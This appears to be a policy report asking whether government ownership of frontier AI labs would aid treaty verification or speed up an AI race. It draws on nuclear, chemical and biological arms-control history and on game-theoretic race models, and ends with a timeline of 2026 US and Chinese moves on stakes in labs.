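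The European example is a better argument for voting power than for share ownership alone. Lower Saxony has influence at Volkswagen because German law requires more than 80% of the votes for major decisions, so its 20% is enough to block them. OpenAI's reported offer includes no known equivalent of this blocking power. Wilkins and Tucker's argument is a good reason to take the Sanders bill seriously, but it gives little support to a 5% stake that would mainly pay a small dividend.

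If the aim is only to share the money, a tax is simpler. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, responded to the news of OpenAI's offer with "JUST. TAX. THEM." Alaska's fund is closer to a tax than to Altman's plan, because the state built it from oil revenue instead of taking shares in the oil companies. But a tax on profits would raise almost nothing from OpenAI while it is losing billions of dollars a year, whereas shares have value as soon as someone is willing to buy them.

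Schena, who has studied sovereign funds for nearly 20 years, thinks the government would have to settle many questions before any of these schemes could work, including who chooses the companies and what happens if their shares fall. The government receives the income from the stakes it already owns with no specific purpose attached. In a June 2026 survey, about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half of the AI companies' stock to a public fund, but Schena doubts that Washington has the consensus or discipline to run one.

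## State ownership and inspection in nuclear, chemical and biological arms control

Some argue that state ownership would help verify agreements because the owner could order a lab to admit inspectors. Experience with older technologies can test this argument. Governments have checked one another's nuclear and chemical work for decades, at sites with every kind of owner, but they have failed to agree on how to check biological work. The first people to study the problem closely thought that inspection would fail if nations owned the dangerous plants.

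### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US secretary of state asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee on the international control of atomic energy. Acheson's committee gave the detailed work to a board of five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and executives at Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell.

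Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) started from the idea most people had at the time, that countries would promise not to build bombs but keep their own uranium mines, reactors and enrichment plants under international inspection. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* explains why they gave this up. Uranium goes through mostly the same steps whether it is meant for a power station or a bomb, so an inspector at a legal plant would have to work out what the owner meant to do with the product. Inspectors would need to know as much as the operators, because they could not search for a factory that used a process they had never heard of. A single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need about 300 inspectors. They would question staff of every rank, keep track of where scientists worked and see industrial secrets, which Americans would probably resent as much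 as anyone. Few good scientists would want the job. Worse, a government that merely suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to cheat too.

Their alternative was an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would do the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Countries and companies could keep safer work, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine. They could also run small research reactors and, later, power stations on "denatured" fuel, which contained additives that made it hard to use in a bomb.

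Inspectors would still be needed under this plan, but their work would be much simpler. If only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The consultants compared such a mine to a red light. They also wanted the Authority to spread its plants among countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing the ones on its territory.

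The consultants objected to plants owned by national governments as much as to private plants under government control, because either kind would belong to one side of a rivalry. Their argument supports international ownership, which some people now propose for AI labs, and counts against nationalization. It also relied on two technical forecasts that later evidence did not support. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) notes that after 25 years nobody had shown that denaturing worked. Prospectors had meanwhile found uranium where the experts of 1946 had not expected any.

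### What Baruch changed and why Moscow refused

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the United Nations. Mining executives urged Baruch to drop international ownership of mines, and one of his advisers, John Hancock, thought such ownership violated the rights of private enterprise. When Hancock said he preferred inspection, Acheson warned him that the Russians would not accept it.

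In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. Uranium would come under the Authority's "dominion", a word vague enough to allow national or private ownership of mines. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the control system was working. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not give up the weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own.

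Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish its own violators. He later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said that the proposed inspections were incompatible with national sovereignty. Moscow eventually offered periodic inspections of declared plants, but it refused to let inspectors stay permanently and proposed almost nothing about secret plants. The Soviet state owned all its industry and could have opened any factory by decree, but owning the factories did not make it more willing to open them.

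The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* summarizes Stalin's cables, which suggest that the plan's details mattered little. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that his country appeared to oppose all verification. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then proposed permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up.

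In December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department, describes the plan as a "dead letter" by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. A better arrangement for owning mines seems unlikely to have prevented the test.

The commission kept working anyway and made some more practical proposals in September 1947. Inspectors would sometimes need a warrant from a national or international court, based on probable cause, before searching a site for hidden activity. Congress adopted much the same requirement for chemical plants fifty years later.

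### Who owned the uranium

The United States nationalized its nuclear material during the talks. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Atomic Archive) includes a programme for "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material". In 1954 Congress let companies build reactors, but the government still owned the fuel and leased it to them.

A decade later, the federal ownership rule had become a nuisance to a growing industry. When Johnson signed the bill that ended it, he said the government would keep the control it needed to meet its responsibilities at home and abroad (*Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, 1964). Congress removed an earlier finding that federal title to the material was essential to national defence, according to notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. It added language about material "whether owned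 by the Government or others" and about the government's continued ability to enforce agreements with other countries, according to another CustomsMobile page. The last part of the U.S. Congress' *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) left regulators' powers unchanged. After June 1973, private ownership of fuel for power reactors became compulsory, according to a history held by ICAAD.

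Congress considered whether a government must own dangerous material to control it and to keep its promises about it, and decided that licences were enough. That decision was a weak test of international verification, because the United States had nuclear weapons and chose what inspectors could see. For most of the time that Washington owned all the country's nuclear material, foreigners could check almost none of it. In 1964 it let international inspectors into a power station at Rowe, Massachusetts, that was owned by private utilities.

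In Western Europe, the 1957 treaty that created Euratom, the European atomic energy community, made it the owner of enriched uranium, plutonium and similar material in civil use in its six member states. France had insisted on this. According to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, France argued that a monopoly would best guarantee fair supply and effective controls, but it mainly wanted to stop West Germany from developing an independent atomic industry and to get cheap fuel for its own plants. West Germany resisted until February 1957, when the six governments agreed that Euratom would own only these "special" materials and not ordinary uranium.

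Euratom's ownership of nuclear material is mostly an accounting matter. Whoever holds the material has an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to safeguards and safety rules, and takes any gain or loss in its value. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* lists the supervision of nuclear material separately from its ownership, and Euratom's inspectors get their right of entry from the supervision rules. Euratom owns only material covered by its safeguards, which exclude material for defence, and France tested an atomic bomb in 1960 while a full member.

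Euratom's inspection rules also became outdated, despite its legal title to fissile material. According to the European Commission (2025), an evaluation found that technical change had gradually made the 2005 safeguards rules less effective, and new rules have applied since July 2025.

### Nuclear safeguards at state and private sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants that belong to governments and companies, a task the consultants of 1946 thought hopeless. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, whoever owns it. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA (2025). In 2024 the agency made more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities, according to a press release from the IAEA (2025).

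The basic method is bookkeeping. For each plant and period, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Inspectors use the same calculation whether a ministry or a private utility owns a nuclear plant. They take the measured stock at the start, add everything the plant received or produced, subtract everything it shipped or lost, and compare the result with the measured stock at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, gains 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg. If inspectors measure 107 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kg of plutonium as the rough amount from which someone could make a bomb. A 3 kg gap would therefore matter less than an 8 kg one, but it might still mean that someone was stealing a little at a time. Seals and cameras help to show that nobody has moved material between visits.

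Routine inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works only for material that a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, part of it at Tuwaitha, a state site that the IAEA had been visiting regularly. In 1997 the agency's board approved an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to places other than declared plants, often at 24 hours' notice. By June 2025, 144 states had one in force.

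Under the Additional Protocol's rules on managed access, a host may limit what inspectors see to protect commercial information, safety, or knowledge that would help others build a bomb, but it must still let them settle the question that prompted the inspection. At Rokkasho in Japan, where a company owned by power utilities built a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA installed its own instruments during construction.

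Iran's enrichment plants belong to the state, and inspection there has recently gone much worse. Inspectors have not been able to return to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. In January 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency told Iran that without declarations and access it could not confirm that no material had been diverted (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards impossible. By June the agency had lost track of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade (Al-Monitor, 2026). The Iranian government could have readmitted the inspectors without anyone else's permission, so the obstacle was political.

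### Inspectors in private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans an entire class of weapon. To help enforce the ban, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has to inspect ordinary industry, because some ingredients of chemical weapons have everyday uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink and can also be turned into mustard gas.

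Companies report their production to their own government, which passes the figures to the OPCW. The rules for commercial plants depend on the chemical.

| Type of chemical | Example | Inspections usually possible above | Notice | Longest normal visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 10 tonnes a year | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
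| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as sarin, and allows only small quantities under much tighter control. At a commercial plant, inspectors compare records with equipment and stocks, and look for signs that someone has made a Schedule 1 chemical. If they take samples, they can set their instruments to report only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, so they do not learn the plant's recipes. Before the OPCW cut back its travel in 2020, it inspected about 240 industrial sites a year, out of several thousand. This makes cheating at a declared plant risky, but a small producer might go many years without a visit.

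The 1998 American law that implemented the convention shows how private ownership complicates inspection. In 1978 the Supreme Court had ruled that government safety inspectors generally needed a warrant to enter a workplace if the owner refused them. Under the 1998 law, officials first ask the company for consent, which it can refuse for any reason. If it refuses, a routine inspection requires an administrative warrant, which a judge can issue on evidence that the site was properly chosen, without suspicion of a crime. A challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

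The law also exempts confidential business information from freedom-of-information requests, punishes officials who leak it, and lets companies sue the US government for damage that inspectors do. When the Senate approved the convention, it required that samples collected in the United States stay in American laboratories.

The greatest American exception to inspection protects the state, since the 1998 law lets the president refuse any inspection he thinks may threaten national security. Critics pointed out that other governments could claim the same right. No company has a comparable power, because a judge can overrule its refusal.

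Private ownership has made the inspections slower and more legalistic, but it has not prevented them. The American chemical industry's main association helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied for its approval. The treaty restricted trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out, so companies stood to lose sales if the United States did not join. They also had years to test the procedures in trial inspections, and saw that inspectors would not expose their trade secrets.

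States have committed the best-documented violations since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined the convention in 2013. The OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile by September 2017, yet six months later someone used a Russian-developed nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. These cases do not show that state ownership causes cheating, because governments have stronger motives than chemical companies to make nerve agents. Private groups can also make nerve agents. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin made in its own plant from chemicals bought through front companies.

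Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are meant to find undeclared sites. A team can arrive at 12 hours' notice, and the host has no right to refuse it. The host can, however, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose. No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, probably because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing and might invite one in return.

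### Biopreparat

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, began a huge expansion of its germ weapons programme around the time it signed. It put much of the work in Biopreparat, a state enterprise that officially developed vaccines and other medical products.

Biopreparat made some medicines, which gave it a reason to own fermenters and grow dangerous bacteria. According to its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, it had about 30,000 employees at its height. It ran institutes near Moscow, in Leningrad and in Siberia, and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could have produced anthrax by the tonne in wartime. Western intelligence services were suspicious, particularly after an anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979. Soviet officials blamed the deaths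 on tainted meat.

A private drug company would have had trouble keeping such a secret, because it would have needed customers for its products and investors willing to pay for idle factories. The Soviet state was Biopreparat's sole owner and funder, and it also controlled the press and decided who could travel. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's Leningrad institute, exposed the program after he defected to Britain in 1989.

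American and British officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, to allow visits. A joint team toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The hosts, Alibek among them, had orders to conceal the work and used long meals and speeches to shorten the working day. At the Siberian institute, a technician told David Kelly, a British inspector, that the staff were working with smallpox virus, but senior staff denied it. The Soviet Union collapsed before the two sides had agreed on what the visitors had seen, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

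That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to allow visits to one another's non-military biological sites. Russia let foreigners into former Biopreparat institutes, and in return Russian officials visited American sites in 1994, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. The Russian state never let foreigners into its military laboratories, although it owned them and had complete legal authority to open them.

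### The rejection of the biological weapons protocol

After these disclosures, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to give the treaty some means of verification. The draft of spring 2001 ran to about 200 pages. Governments would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and factories, accepted some randomly chosen visits, and allowed investigations of suspected violations. Hosts could have used managed access throughout.

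On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not accept the draft, even with amendments. He argued that it would not detect cheating and would endanger both national security and confidential business information. His first argument was reasonable. A weapons maker needs only a small sample of bacteria, can grow more in the equipment used for vaccines, and can sterilize everything before inspectors arrive. Inspectors cannot account for bacteria by quantity, as they do for plutonium, because bacteria multiply.

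The two kinds of secret are harder to separate. American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits because they feared a visitor might leave with a valuable microbe or details of a production process, and Pfizer's experience with the Russian team had not reassured them. But European governments, which also had drug companies to protect, were willing to accept the text, and Britain had run trial visits at its own sites. Company secrets were therefore probably not an insurmountable obstacle.

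The New York Times reported that September on secret American biodefence projects. Officials had built a small germ factory from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do the same, and they planned to reproduce a Russian strain of anthrax that might defeat vaccines. The government called the work defensive and legal, but it would have been hard to explain to visiting foreign inspectors.

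If the US government had owned Pfizer and its competitors in 2001, it could have overruled the companies' objections to visits, but it would still have had its own biodefence projects to hide. It would also have owned the companies' trade secrets, and might have guarded them more closely as state property.

### What made verification possible

State ownership was neither necessary nor sufficient for verification. Inspectors have worked for decades in private chemical plants and private nuclear power stations, while Biopreparat and Iraq's secret programme belonged to states. The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles allows a direct comparison. For 13 years, each side stationed inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, belonged to the state, and the American one, at Magna in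 Utah, belonged to the company Hercules. Both arrangements worked, with some quarrels. The inspectors needed only to check whether anything leaving the factory was big enough to hold a banned missile, and did not roam inside.

South Africa is the strongest case for state ownership. Its government secretly built six atomic bombs, dismantled them and disclosed the programme in 1993. Because the state owned the whole programme, the government was able to open the records and sites to the IAEA with a single political decision. State ownership can make verification quick once a government wants to prove that it has complied. But it had also helped South Africa keep its bombs secret for more than a decade.

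Inspection worked best where there was something physical to count or measure, such as plutonium or missiles, and worst in biology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes basing AI inspections on advanced chips partly because they can be counted. Inspectors also needed the right to go beyond the sites that governments declared. The IAEA lacked this right in Iraq, and OPCW members have it on paper but have never used it. Managed access helped to persuade both state and private owners to admit inspectors, but it could not persuade governments that were hiding a weapons programme.

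Governments admitted inspectors when they stood to lose something by refusing, such as trade in chemicals or the other side's agreement to give up its missiles. When a government was determined to cheat, outsiders usually learned of it from insiders such as Pasechnik. A private company's staff can resign and talk to a regulator or a newspaper, whereas employees of a secret state programme may face prison for doing so. In this respect, state ownership probably made verification harder.

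## Whether state ownership would speed up the race

The Manhattan Project and the Soviet crash programme that followed it are weak evidence that national ownership would speed up the AI race, though people who expect it to do so often think of them. Both governments would probably have hurried regardless of who owned the factories. Small mathematical models of competing AI developers are more useful here because they separate the reasons a developer might skimp on safety, which lets one ask which of those reasons change when a government becomes the owner.

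### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions lower a team's score. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

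A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. If µ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

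Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Taking a win from a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

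If µ/(en) is greater than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with both enmity (e) and the number of teams (n).

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows the capabilities of all teams. The table applies their formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
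|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, a result that surprised the researchers. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so it takes less care when the race is close. Adding teams usually increases the danger too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

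### A two-team example

A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why trust matters as well as enmity. Two equal teams each choose between full safety and cutting corners. If only one team cuts corners, it is sure to win, but its AI causes a disaster 20% of the time. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time.

If both teams stay safe, each has an expected payoff of 1 − e/2, where e is the level of enmity between them. A team that cuts corners while its rival stays safe has an expected payoff of 0.8. A team with a safe rival therefore does at least as well by staying safe only if e is at most 0.4. The table gives a team's expected payoff at a low and a high level of enmity.

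| What the team and its rival do | e = 0.3 | e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay safe | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| The team cuts corners, the rival stays safe | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The team stays safe, the rival cuts corners | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Both cut corners | 0.68 | 0.48 |

At e = 0.8, each team does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stayed safe. At e = 0.3, each team does best by matching its rival, so both staying safe and both cutting corners are equilibria, meaning that neither team gains by changing its choice alone. A team at e = 0.3 should stay safe only if it is at least 71% sure that its rival will. At e = 0.1, it needs to be only 21% sure.

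*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a similar game with different payoffs. If players must choose to be always safe or always unsafe, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe when unsafe development carries less than about a 52% risk of disaster. Between 52% and 92%, both being safe is also an equilibrium, and above 92% it is the only one. Players in the experiment tended to choose unsafe development when they fell behind.

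### What a government owner would change

The relevant enmity, e, is that of whoever decides how much safety work to do. A private lab that loses to a rival loses sales and perhaps its independence, but its staff can find other jobs and some of its investors may hold shares in the winner. A government may think that losing to a hostile power would leave the country at that power's mercy. If the government takes over decisions about safety work, the lab may begin to behave as if e were close to 1.

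Nationalization could also cut the number of teams. When no team knows any team's capability, even its own, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so a merger makes the race safer only if it cuts the number of teams by a larger factor than it raises enmity. Suppose five labs with an enmity of 0.5 become two national projects with an enmity of 1. By the first table, the risk falls from 60% to 50% if no team knows any team's capability, and stays at 67% if every team knows every team's capability. If there were only three labs at the start, the risk would rise from 33% to 50% when no capabilities are known. The model unrealistically gives every pair of teams the same enmity, but the example shows that the two effects can easily cancel out.

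A government's stake in a foreign rival might instead reduce its enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study a promise by companies to share very large profits, which could have a similar effect. If the whole prize were profit and a government owned a fraction f of its rival, its enmity would fall from e to (1 − f)e. To get from 0.8 to 0.4, it would need to own half of the rival, and no sovereign fund owns close to that much of a frontier lab. Even small stakes are now difficult between the United States and China, since Washington restricts American investment in Chinese AI and Beijing has reportedly told some labs to refuse American money. Besides, the enmity between the two governments is mostly about military power, which dividends would not change.

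Public money could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on who gets it. In the Armstrong model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. The leader can therefore be more cautious if public money widens its lead, but less so if the money helps a follower catch up. China's AI fund invested in a follower.

A government project would probably be more secretive than a company that sells its models. By Armstrong's reasoning, that might make the race safer, but Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms share a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of that research. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium is racing. At moderate levels,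 racing and restraint are both equilibria, and at high levels only restraint is. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

The disagreement comes from how often the players move. In Armstrong's model, teams choose once, so knowing about their rivals can only tempt them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and can speed up when a rival does. Real labs release new AI models every few months and respond to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the facts. If so, a secretive state lab would make restraint less likely. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

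### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work that people do. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task, would defeat its own purpose. They accept its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

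If both assumptions hold, a Chinese government that saw an American project nearing success would expect to lose its nuclear deterrent. To prevent this, it might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. If Chinese spies could steal the work, the project would speed up China's own work, and if they could not, China would have more reason to attack. A machine strong enough to defeat any army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and a race leaves less time to learn how to prevent that. Even if the project succeeded, it would give a few officials or executives enough power to threaten American democracy.

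Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments are in a trust dilemma, like the teams in the example at e = 0.3. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. A government with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that the other will. This threshold is much lower than in the two-team example because Katzke and Futerman assume that racing is very bad even for the winner.

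They also show how a government could reasonably make the dangerous choice. Suppose American officials think they have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. If they put China's chance at 5%, they won't. State ownership seems most likely to speed up the race by raising this estimate. If Beijing nationalized its labs, American officials would probably think China more likely to build a superintelligence, whatever the labs were actually doing.

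The Cairo Review describes how such a cycle might start, with progress in either country leading to a takeover in the other. It says a Chinese breakthrough could push Washington towards a takeover, as could evidence that a rival had combined frontier models with its military or intelligence systems. Beijing could respond the same way to evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms whose aims differed from the state's. Comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons make this worse, because Beijing may take an American executive's remark as a statement of government policy. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the comparison because his chips have countless civilian uses.

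But the same article gives a reason to doubt that ownership matters much. Analysts in each country already treat the other's private labs as arms of the state, although the article finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved with the Chinese military. A formal takeover would have less effect on rivals who already assumed that the state controlled the labs.

Models of rivalry between states also can't settle whether state ownership would speed up the race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states choose whether to race or pause, and the result depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about the technology. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps how a rival's gains lead a country to expand its own computing power and try to damage the rival's. Neither model includes ownership of the labs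 as a variable. Treating each country as a single player assumes that the government already decides, which is what nationalization is supposed to bring about. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be players.

### One national project instead of several labs

The opposing argument is that a government could end the race among its own labs. The fullest discussion is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note. A single project would have no Western competitors. The gain might be smaller than it looks, though, because teams within one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain several private labs without merging them. Competition also has some benefits, since rival labs look for faults in each other's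 models and publish safety research to seem more responsible.

The effect on China is harder to predict. Forethought focuses mainly on the size of the American lead, because a country that is far ahead has more room to slow down later. Pooling the Western labs' computing power might extend that lead, so a faster American project could reduce racing. Several things could cancel this out. China might merge its own labs, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. It would also be harder to steal from but a more tempting target.

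Forethought thinks the net effect of merging the labs on the race between the two countries is unclear, but its best guess is that a merger would intensify the race. It weakly opposes a merger overall, mainly because a single project would concentrate so much power.

The strongest argument that state ownership would not speed up the race is that an owner can order a halt. A lab that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors, whereas one government could stop all the American labs at once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) tries to estimate the benefit. It models three labs progressing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the same research effort for all of them, they take 69 months, with a chance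 of about 4%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted other parts of the model to match, so the numbers are illustrative and the comparison is more informative. His common rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff, which is roughly what a single owner of all three would choose. It works much better than restraint by one lab, because the others slow down only part of the way. It also works better than more safety research alone. If every lab put 25% of its computing power into safety research, five times the baseline share, the risk under racing would fall only to about 54%.

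A government does not need shares to impose the same limit on every lab, since it could do so by law. It may not need them to create a single project either. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a government could come close to banning large training runs elsewhere by monopolizing computing power, without nationalizing any company. Ownership would let officials stop work inside a lab directly, but they would still have to be willing to do it. Forethought points out that a government that merged the labs to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause when a pause would be most useful.

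Foreign labs would also remain outside the common rule. Gan deals with restraint between countries in a separate paper and says little in his main model about how an American limit would work if Chinese labs kept going. If those labs were close behind, an American halt might affect who wins the race more than how fast it goes.

### From Manus to DeepSeek to the American proposals

Between April and July 2026, China banned Meta's purchase of Manus and its state fund bought a stake in DeepSeek, while Washington began to debate public stakes in US labs. If each step was a response to the one before, a government should have begun its move after its rival's, and its officials should have mentioned the rival when they explained it.

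| Step | When the idea began | Main reason given in public |
|---|---|---|
| China tells some labs to refuse American money, April | After Meta bought Manus in December 2025 | A response to the Manus deal, according to press reports |
| China's AI fund buys DeepSeek shares, June | China set up the fund in January 2025 | Technological self-sufficiency |
| Sanders proposes a 50% levy, June | He asked for public stakes in chipmakers in 2022 | Sharing the wealth from AI |
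| Trump suggests partnerships, June | Talks with OpenAI began in 2025 | Profit for the public |
| OpenAI offers 5%, July | Altman raised the idea in early 2025 | Sharing the gains from AI |

The restrictions on American capital are the clearest reaction. Bloomberg described them as part of Beijing's broader response to the Manus deal, though according to MLex's *China denies plans to restrict US investment in AI startups* (2026), a spokesperson for the planning agency denied in May that China had ever barred its companies from taking foreign investment. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* traces the Manus ban to growing pressure from both governments. Washington had restricted investment in Chinese AI more than a year earlier. But Beijing was reacting to a purchase by a private company and to American rules, neither of which involved a government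 buying shares in a lab.

The link from Manus to DeepSeek is weaker. China had set up the AI fund 15 months before the Manus ban. Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* reports that in March 2025 officials also announced a state venture fund for advanced technology, which they expected to bring in $138 billion. The first reports of DeepSeek's talks with a state investor came nine days after the ban, and such talks usually take longer to arrange. Officials probably had the plan already, though the Manus affair may have made them keener. It makes sense for a government that discourages American money to offer its own, and China Daily described state investment in the country's AI start-ups as a national push for self-sufficiency.

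There is almost no sign that the American proposals were a response to DeepSeek. By June, Trump had been in talks with OpenAI for more than a year, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributed his interest to the prospect of profit. His remarks surprised some leading AI companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026), which suggests he was improvising more than following a strategy.

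In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Sebastian Mallaby also suggested a domestic motive. He guessed that Altman wanted investors to see the government as OpenAI's chief salesperson. He cited a New York Times report that, after the government bought a stake in Intel, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had asked other technology leaders to consider the company's chips. China came up mainly as a comparison, when Mallaby's co-host said that this sounded "kind of Chinese".

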